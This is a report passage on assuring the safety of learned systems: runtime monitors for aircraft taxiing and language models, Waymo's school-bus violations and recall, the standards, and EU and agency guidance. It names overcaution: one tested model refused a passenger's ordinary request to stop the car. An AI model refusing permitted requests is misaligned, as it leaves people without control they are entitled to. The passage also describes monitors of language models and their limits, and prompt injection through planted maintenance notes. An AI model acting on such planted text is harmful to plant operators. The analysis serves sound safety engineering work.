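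### When nobody can write the check

Monitoring works for this task because many steering outputs are acceptable and the one limit, staying on the pavement, is easy to state. A few seconds of poor steering do no harm within that limit, and the aircraft's position is easy to measure without the network. Cofer asks whether designers can always find monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component, and for many perception tasks they probably can't.

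Obstacles are harder to monitor than the aircraft's position, because a monitor that only checks whether the aircraft is on the centreline will not detect a baggage cart parked there. To determine whether a network has missed the cart, the monitor must detect the cart by other means. In a later collision-avoidance problem, Cofer's monitor can use ADS-B, the radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their positions, but objects such as a lost wheel or a stray dog don't send this signal. Radar or laser sensors could help, though interpreting their signals may again require complex software.

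Boeing has since worked with EASA on a broader system. Boeing describes a learned perception subsystem that detects and classifies objects and markings and sends the results to a control subsystem, which operates the steering, thrust and brakes under pilot oversight. The pilots therefore act as a monitor, but they need time to notice an error and take over. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing demonstrated machine-learning taxi and runway-safety systems in the EASA project to help establish regulatory requirements. In taxi tests at a NASA site in California, pilots aboard a Cessna Caravan mostly kept their hands off the controls (Boeing, 2025). Boeing then began analysing whether everything had worked as designed and had not yet committed to a test on a jetliner.

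A network's own uncertainty may offer a partial check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a system that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from runway images. High uncertainty could trigger a fallback before the aircraft crosses any limit. But if the estimate and its uncertainty come from the same misleading image, the network may be both wrong and confident. The fallback is also harder to design for landing than for taxiing, because an aircraft on approach cannot simply stop.

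### Monitors around language models

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) reviews research on run-time monitoring of language models and proposes three layers of checks. Suppose a language model helps operators reset the pressure vessel's trip after a shutdown. A syntactic monitor would reject any command that is not on a fixed list. A semantic monitor would reject a reset while two transmitters read 2.6 bar or more. A predictive monitor would estimate whether the model's current actions are likely to end badly.

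RvLLM, one of the systems that Ferrando describes, checks a model's responses against safety constraints. If a response fails, the system tries again or gives no answer. Giving no answer is a sensible fallback for an assistant, but not for a model that is supposed to open the valve. Trying again also takes time, which would count as delay in the braking formula.

Pro2Guard, a predictive monitor, represents an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the TaxiNet system in the same way. Suppose an agent proposes an early reset in 10% of runs, and 20% of those proposals lead to an unsafe action. The risk of an unsafe action is 2% at the start and 20% after the proposal. A monitor with a limit of 10% would intervene at the proposal, before any unsafe action. The calculation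 is exact, but its probabilities are only as accurate as the data used to estimate them, and the chain may omit kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

Another approach measures how stable a model's answer is under small changes to the input. This can reveal uncertainty, but a model that gives the same wrong answer each time will pass, as with the unanimous wrong votes in Checker Jumping.

Ferrando also wants language models to draft rules for the monitors from written requirements and to predict what will happen next. He insists that enforcement stay formal and that the monitor discard predictions it cannot verify. Letting a prediction trigger an intervention earlier, but never delay one, would be safer still, because a wrong prediction would then cause only an unnecessary stop. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. Ferrando thinks certification rules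 would have to change before evidence collected during operation could count alongside traditional verification.

All these monitors work best when the model's output is an action with a measurable effect. If a model summarises alarms for an operator, a program can check that every high-priority alarm appears in the summary, but it can't easily check whether the wording makes a serious alarm seem routine. Free text is also hard to check when it is an input. ASTM's input manager can reject a compass heading of 400 degrees because it is out of range, but a maintenance note that transmitter 2 is in good condition can be well formed and still be false.

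## Robotaxis and the stopped school bus

A robotaxi has no pilot on board to take over, and it has to obey far more rules than an aircraft following a painted line. One of the shortest rules protects children getting on and off school buses. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News. In 2025 and 2026, driverless cars run by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly drove past such buses.

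The rule requires a car to stop before reaching a stopped school bus that is showing its signals, and to stay there until the signals go off. This is shorter than the valve rule, but its inputs are harder to obtain. The valve rule uses a number from a pressure transmitter, while a car has to work out from its sensors whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus, whether its lights are flashing, and whether a median exempts traffic on the other side, as it does in many states.

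### Violations before and after the fix

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor's staff screen the footage, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. By 20 November 2025, about three months into the school year, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one of them, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

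The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, was already investigating Waymo. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a school bus that was letting students off, and on 17 October NHTSA opened an inquiry titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

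Waymo's engineers identified a software fault that month. The company's account is in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo sent a fix to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district replied on 20 November that it had recorded five violations since 5 November, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

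On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it had suspended service during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software, so the recall didn't change how the cars drove, but it put the fault and the remedy on public record.

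In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours around seven school buses in a district parking lot. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives a lower total of 23 for Austin at the end of January, and nine for Atlanta since May 2025.

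Waymo said its performance had improved materially, but the Austin figures are only weak evidence of that. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 school weeks up to 20 November, then five in roughly the next five school weeks. At the earlier rate, it would have recorded about seven in the second period, and chance could easily explain the difference.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that, according to NHTSA, "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update. Austin's published counts up to January can't account for that majority, so NHTSA must have counted later incidents or ones from other sources. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School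 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total remains confidential.

The fix did not end the problem, since most of the incidents came after it. This does not mean that the cars got worse, because the period since the update is about a year, while the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, carried by The Straits Times). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera records it and the police act.

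### What went wrong inside the car

Driving software perceives what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do, and plans the car's own movement. Waymo attributes the recalled behaviour to prediction and planning. Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. The fix stops the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped.

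On this account, the car had seen the bus and had begun to yield. A wrong prediction then made two instructions conflict, and the software chose the wrong one. Road rules do sometimes conflict. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) gives the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now cross the line as a person would. Nobody can list every such conflict with its right answer, so driving as a whole has no complete specification. However, the law does specify what to do when a school bus has its signals active.

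Waymo's explanation can't account for every incident. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, although Austin alone had documented 19 violations. Atlanta's count begins in May, before the August release. The Austin district's transportation director also said that some cars did not stop at all, whereas the recall concerns cars that were stopped or stopping.

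Waymo gave a different cause for the Atlanta incident. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the company said the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. That would be a perception problem. Waymo's recall report dates the first known case of the software fault to 22 September but doesn't name the city. If both accounts describe the same car, they are hard to reconcile, because a car that had not detected the signals would have had no reason to wait for the bus.

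The best-documented incident happened after the fix, and a person made the decisive mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

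The preliminary report establishes that the agent answered incorrectly, but not why the car needed to ask, what the agent could see, or what the car would have done without a reply. NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the report in March 2026. Still, the car had correctly stopped, and one mistaken reply was enough to make it proceed.

A simple run-time monitor could hold any car that has stopped for a school bus until the signals go off. It might have prevented the failures Waymo described in its recall account, where the car had already recognised the bus. It would not have helped in Atlanta if the car never detected the signals. It would have worked on 12 January only if it could read the signals better than the software that had sent the request for help. It would also need some way to release a car stuck behind a bus with a jammed stop arm, probably through a remote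 agent.

### Fewer crashes and a broken rule

Waymo defends its safety record by comparing it with that of human drivers. In October 2025, it claimed a fivefold reduction in crashes with injuries and a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus*. In December, The Wall Street Journal reported Waymo's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and a total of 100 million driverless miles in five cities. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* puts the claimed reduction in serious-injury crashes at 95% in November 2026. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so at two million miles a week it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, or more if the weekly mileage grew.

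These comparisons divide the number of crashes of a given severity by the miles driven and compare the result with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The result depends heavily on that estimate. Police records miss many minor crashes between human drivers, and people also drive on roads and in weather that a robotaxi company may avoid. Records of serious crashes are more complete, but serious crashes are rarer. Suppose that robotaxis had two serious crashes and human drivers would have had 20 over the same distance. The reduction is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 99%, before any allowance for errors in the human figure. Even a 64% reduction would be a large improvement. Waymo calculated its own percentages, but reductions this large are unlikely to come entirely from the choice of benchmark.

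None of this conflicts with the school bus violations, because crash rates cover all miles driven and very few of those miles involve a stopped school bus. If each of Austin's 24 violations had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, together they would add 0.024 expected injuries over many millions of miles, too few for any crash statistic to detect. The absence of collisions in those 24 passes proves little about the danger, because the collision risk could still be as high as 12% per pass at 95% confidence. The true risk is surely much lower. Waymo points out that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance kept working as they drove past.

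The crash data support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. To support the claim that they stop for school buses, Waymo would have to count violations per encounter. It says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than people, but neither the news reports nor the recall filing gives the number of encounters. If there were 3,000 a week for 20 weeks, the 33 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta would be about one in 1,800 encounters. But the encounters are from every city, and the violations are from only two. If a tenth of the encounters were in Austin, its 24 violations would be one in 250.

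Comparison with other drivers in Austin is also inconclusive. The district issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles of all kinds in the same period, so Waymo's share was about 0.3%, but nobody has published Waymo's share of the traffic around buses. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. Comparing Waymo with that figure is partly unfair, because its fleet passes far more buses than any one driver. Still, a citation to one person affects only that driver, while a fault in shared software can recur in some 3,000 cars until someone finds and removes it.

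In a different kind of case, a Waymo car hit a child near her school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle, and she had minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car handled the emergency better than a person would have. NHTSA is asking how the car should behave near a school when children are arriving, before any emergency arises.

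### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are so rare per mile that a comparison of death rates needs far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 how many miles without a fatality would show that automated cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The human rate in their study was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The arithmetic is that of the failure-free tests at Sizewell B, but at 95% confidence:

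n ≈ −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet covering two million miles a week would need about 2.6 years. One fatality during that time would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, but Waymo changes its software often.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues examine whether evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the mileage needed. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor start from a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, with a fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile or lower. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with that belief gives the lowest final confidence, so that unjustified assumptions can't raise it.

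When the cars have had no fatalities, the worst distribution is easy to find. It puts the 90% exactly at the 100-times-safer rate, because any lower rate would make a clean record even more likely and so help the cars' case. It puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, since cars that only just fail the requirement are the hardest to expose. The odds that the cars meet the requirement therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a fatality improves the odds slightly, and after n miles they are

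9 × e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n)

Setting this equal to 19 gives n = ln(19/9) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles. The table shows how this mileage changes with the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues report the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the same formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the cars are 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers |
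|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The reduction of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the 90%, so that figure needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by the usual methods. This seems reasonable for fatal crashes. It would not help with the school bus rule, because a subsystem that prevents collisions would not act when a car drives slowly past a bus and nobody is in the way.

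Zhao and colleagues also accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation, even though the learned software changes, because they think the safety subsystems might have the largest effect on the result. They expect the learned software to improve with experience. Waymo's August 2025 release shows that an update can also introduce a new failure, so miles driven before an update are weak evidence about the updated software.

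Testing whether the cars obey the school-bus rule takes far less data than measuring their fatality rate. About 3,000 representative encounters with stopped school buses without a violation would give 95% confidence that the cars fail fewer than one time in 1,000. Waymo's cars have thousands of these encounters a week, so the company could collect enough within days or weeks of each release, provided that an independent reviewer checked every encounter and the sample included awkward angles, low sun and different makes of bus.

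### What the road-vehicle standards ask

ISO 26262 is the oldest of four documents that cover most of this subject. It adapts IEC 61508 to cars and deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including software faults. Developers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. Each hazard gets an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, except the mildest, which get none. A potentially fatal hazard that nobody could control gets D if the situation is common but only A if it is very rare. A hazard involving stopped school buses can therefore get a lower grade because cars rarely encounter them, even though a child in the road is just as vulnerable.

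ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from an inadequate specification or from the limits of sensors and algorithms. Developers following the standard look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If Waymo's explanation is right, a bus that the software predicts is about to move is a triggering condition, and it became known through field reports only after children had been exposed to it.

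ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, show that their data sets suit those requirements, test the trained model, and monitor it in service. For the school bus, they would have to show that the training and test data include stop arms seen from a side street, as in Atlanta.

UL 4600 is a standard for driverless vehicles that requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle and its operation. It prescribes no particular technology or pass mark, but it lists topics the safety case must address, including remote assistance and software changes. It also requires an independent assessment. Developers must choose indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in service, whether a claim in the safety case is false. School bus violations per 1,000 encounters would be an obvious indicator.

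The standards accept safety cases because nobody can write down the correct action for every traffic scene. Requiring developers to prove that the software meets a complete specification would rule out automated driving, including cars that would save lives. Instead, they can state an acceptable level of risk, test the scenarios they know about, estimate what they have missed, and commit to correcting it.

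A safety case can hide a specific failure in an overall average. A developer could argue that its fleet causes fewer injuries than human drivers and treat school bus violations as a small part of the total. Waymo's board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. That comparison is relevant to overall risk but not to whether the car obeys the law. A better safety case would treat compliance with the school bus rule as a separate claim, with its own evidence and a limit on violations that the developer sets before release. Developers should specify the parts of a task that have a fixed correct answer, even when they have no specification for the rest.

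### Language models at the controls

Some researchers and manufacturers propose using language models in driving, for example to turn a passenger's spoken request into a manoeuvre. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) of the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested one such open-source system, Talk2Drive. A speech program, Whisper, transcribes the passenger's words, and a language model uses the transcript and a description of the scene to select a script that controls the vehicle. The researchers spoke 30 requests to the system with each of four models, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park, and measured the time from speech to command. The last column gives the distance a car would cover in the slowest case at 35 mph, the speed limit on the street in the NTSB report.

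| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 72 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 71 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 82 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105 s | 1.6 km |

Transcription took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds of this delay on average, so a model that received sensor data directly would respond sooner. For control, the longest delay matters more than the average, because a braking distance must allow for the worst case. ISO 21448 covers such delays as a performance limit.

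Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason in writing before they answer are entirely unsuitable for automotive use. Their evidence is too limited to support this, since it comes from one preview model and another whose test they abandoned because it was so slow. Smaller models running on the car's own computer might be much faster. But the conflict they point to is real, because language models in the running-sum tests had to write out their working to carry out long procedures, and that takes time.

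At the intersection, a researcher said "Stop here please", and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models stopped the car. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a problem of value alignment, which in ISO/PAS 8800 means that a system's behaviour matches human values and intentions. The supplier trains a model to refuse some requests, and the car maker, which had no part in that training, has to find out which ones. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests methods such as adversarial testing and telling the model which values to follow, but Feakins and colleagues find these methods largely untested for this use.

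On another run, the researcher asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. Whisper produced an empty transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. A safe design would do nothing new when a command is missing, just as step 2 of the valve rule counts a missing reading as high. A few lines of ordinary code could catch an empty transcript before it reached the model, but not one that was wrong but plausible.

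The models chose the same script as a simple keyword program 57% to 70% of the time. This agreement does not measure accuracy, because the keyword program was unreliable. It answered "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left, and all four models did the same. Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often any of these failures would occur on the road, and Feakins and colleagues present the results only as proof that the failures are possible. Their draft safety case remains incomplete for delay and value alignment, partly because nobody has yet shown how a run-time monitor for such a system would work.

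## Industrial plants: official guidance and European machinery law

An industrial plant spreads sensing, decision-making and control across many computers, so its owner can choose which ones a language model may access. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies published advice on this choice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the FBI, the US National Security Agency and cyber agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

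Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, from a single valve to a dam. The advice is mostly about cyber security, but the agencies use "safety" only to mean functional safety and refer to IEC 61508 for the definition.

### The layers of a plant

The agencies use the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The predictive models in the table are trained to classify or forecast from data such as sensor readings.

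| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Source of training data, mainly for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Predictive models that alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble |
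| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including stored plant data | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

The agencies say that predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The guidance is describing common practice here and does not restrict either type of model to those levels.

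The Level 1 entry matters most for safety. A small model that helps a local controller maintain a known safe state comes close to performing a safety function, and the agencies list it without objection. Their advice is not a general ban on AI near the equipment, but they don't specify how reliable such a model must be. The Purdue level doesn't determine the required reliability, because two models in Level 1 controllers can have different roles. A model that balances the load between two pumps is outside the safety function (usage level C in ISO/IEC TR 5469), while one that commands a relief valve carries it out (usage level A1).

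### Advice on language models

In a table of risks, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false response. An operator who believes the response could damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

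Other parts of the guidance also support the agencies' conclusion. Developers usually build randomness into a language model's outputs. The model may respond too slowly for a control system, and engineers may be unable to trace a wrong decision to its cause. Attackers can also hide instructions in text that the model reads (prompt injection). The agencies cite no measured error rates, so the laboratory tests of models following explicit procedures are better evidence for their conclusion than anything in the guidance.

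The wording leaves some important uses unclear. "AI such as LLMs" may or may not include the small models at Level 1, which can misclassify a reading but can't make up text. "Make safety decisions" doesn't obviously cover a model that advises a human decision-maker or rewrites the program that makes the decisions. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person must intervene. These measures may be enough for ordinary control but seem too weak for a safety function, because each update would require starting the tests again.

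The agencies also ask owners to take four precautions:

- Keep a fallback, so that the process can return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.
- Set thresholds for performance and safety, and switch back to systems without AI when the AI's outputs fall below them.
- Limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.
- Send data out of the plant network to the AI, preferably through one-way transfers, instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into it.

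The agencies state that their guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law, so an owner who connected a language model to a safety valve would not break any rule merely by ignoring the guidance. The agencies also give no values for the thresholds, which are difficult to choose. For example, an efficiency threshold wouldn't reveal that an optimiser was saving fuel by running a boiler too close to its pressure limit.

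### One boiler with three kinds of logic

Suppose the pressure vessel is a small steam boiler that normally runs at 1.8 bar. The five-step valve rule opens a relief valve at 2.6 bar. A learned optimiser adjusts the fuel and air to save energy, and a language-model assistant answers operators' questions. The agencies don't discuss such a plant, but following their advice could lead to this arrangement.

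| Component | Level | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure trip, in ordinary code | 1, on its own controller | Its three transmitters and the reset key | The valve command, and a status report to the screens |
| Conventional burner controller | 1 | Burner sensors, pressure and the optimiser's requests | Fuel and air settings, within fixed limits |
| Learned optimiser | 2 | Pressure, steam flow and exhaust-gas readings | Requests to the burner controller only |
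| Language-model assistant | 4 | Exported plant data, manuals and maintenance notes | Text on a screen outside the plant network |

The trip takes no input from either AI component, so neither can change its decision directly. The burner controller rejects any request outside its limits. These include a minimum amount of air, because too little leaves unburned fuel that can explode. If the pressure reaches 2.2 bar or the requests stop arriving, the controller switches from the optimiser's requests to fixed settings. Like a run-time monitor, the controller has to act before the limit is reached.

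Because data flows only one way, the assistant can't send a command to the plant, even if someone has planted an instruction in a maintenance note. It can still wrongly tell an operator that transmitter 2 is reading high because of a known fault and that resetting the trip is safe, and the operator can act on that advice.

In a worked example in the guidance, an imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The system has read-only access to plant data, a separate statistical check looks for unusual predictions, and the company logs every input and output. The only risk listed for a wrong prediction is that the company might replace equipment too early. The example omits what is probably the more dangerous error, in which the AI misses a failure and the generator breaks down in service.

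### Human approval as a safeguard

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that human involvement improves safety, catches errors and keeps staff in practice. They also warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run the plant without it. They give no figures for either claim. An operator's approval can protect the boiler only if the operator has enough time and a source of information other than the AI.

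If the boiler's pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second, it goes from 1.8 to 2.6 bar in eight seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds to read a recommendation, check it against a gauge and approve it will respond 22 seconds too late. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

Approval works better for decisions where waiting is safe. If nobody answers the AI's recommendation to reset the trip, the valve stays open and the boiler remains in its safe state, but if nobody answers its recommendation to open the valve, the boiler may burst. An AI component should therefore need a person's approval to take the boiler out of its safe state, but the conventional trip should never need approval to put it there.

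People can give a wrong answer even when they have enough time, as the remote agent did when replying to the stopped Waymo car in Austin. One case doesn't show how often people approve wrong recommendations. That rate depends on the task, their training and how often the AI has been right before.

A hypothetical plant shows why that last factor matters. Its AI makes 200 recommendations a month, and 1% of them are unsafe. If operators catch 90% of the unsafe ones, one gets through about every five months. Developers then make the AI ten times more reliable, but the operators, who now rarely see a mistake, become less careful and catch only half. One unsafe recommendation now gets through about every ten months, so the plant is only twice as safe as before.

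A plant could measure this by mixing known errors into recommendations on a training simulator. If operators caught all 29 representative errors, the plant could claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90%. The rate in real operation might be lower, since people are likely to pay closer attention when they suspect a test.

Operators can also trust an AI too little. The agencies ask owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks transmitters for drift, detects 95% of real cases, and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound transmitters. If one check in 1,000 involves real drift, 100,000 checks produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 91% of the time but would miss every drifting transmitter.

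The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. This is probably the most useful part of their advice on people, because an operator who reads only the assistant's explanation usually can't discover that it is wrong. Reading an independent pressure gauge before resetting the trip can reveal the error.

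### Machines that learn under EU law

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machines in the European Union must comply with the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation or (EU) 2023/1230. It replaces a directive from 2006 and expressly includes software in its definition of a safety component. It does not cover most aircraft and road vehicles, which have their own laws.

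For some higher-risk categories of machinery, manufacturers can't rely on their own assessment and must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six such categories, including vehicle lifts and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament and Council say the machine-learning components can be riskier because they depend on data, are opaque, and may be autonomous and connected to other systems.

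For example, a neural network performs a safety function if it monitors an industrial press through a camera and stops the press when a hand comes too close. If the network's behaviour counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it, whether the manufacturer buys the network as a separate safety component or builds it into the press. A manufacturer who buys a component that has already passed this assessment need not have the whole press certified again just because it contains that component.

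The workplace safety agency EU-OSHA lists three procedures in the regulation's annexes that involve a notified body. In EU type-examination, the body examines a design and a specimen. In full quality assurance, it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification, it examines an individual machine.

"Self-evolving" is hard to apply to a network whose weights no longer change. The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) excludes software that is incapable of learning or evolving and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, so ordinary code doesn't qualify. A network with fixed weights fits neither description well, because it has stopped learning but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line.

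Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the term as including behaviour learned only during training. Intertek sells assessment services, so it stands to gain from a broad reading, but there are good arguments for one. A frozen network still depends on data and is opaque. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also requires training to end before most components enter service, so if the term covered only components that keep learning in service, a manufacturer who followed the report would hardly ever need a notified body for a learned safety component. However, "evolving" usually means continuing to change. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, a manufacturer with a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to plan for outside assessment.

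The broad reading would have an odd result if the valve and its logic fell under the Machinery Regulation. The small valve network would need assessment by a notified body even if engineers had tested it on all 4.2 million inputs, while ordinary code performing the same five steps would not fall into this category. The law classifies components by how developers made them, and the strength of the evidence matters only once the assessment begins.

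The regulation also requires manufacturers to ensure that a control system with self-evolving behaviour keeps the machine within its defined task and movement space, that it can record data about its safety decisions, and that people can correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must also assess the risks from planned software updates and from any intended change in the machine's behaviour. A factory has to carry out a new assessment itself if it modifies the machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan and the change creates a new or greater risk that calls for significant new protection. Retraining the press's network on the factory's own images could be such a change.

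### Safety components under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds requirements for "high-risk" AI, including requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cyber security. An AI component is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and the product requires a third-party assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component and postponed the requirements. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

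Under the revised definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider decides the intended purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or user assistance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The boiler's optimiser is meant to save fuel, so whether it is a safety component seems to depend on whether its failure would endanger anyone. That depends on what else protects the boiler, and the definition doesn't say whether to assume that the trip works. Even if the trip works, a faulty optimiser may endanger people by triggering the valve too often, which gives the valve more chances to fail. If the burner controller's limits prevent this, a fault in the optimiser only wastes fuel. Those limits make the boiler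 safer, and they also make it easier to argue that the optimiser is not a safety component.

A similar question arises with the assistant. Its supplier can describe it as user assistance, but operators may use it to decide whether to reset the trip, possibly without the supplier's knowledge. A wrong answer could then endanger the operators.

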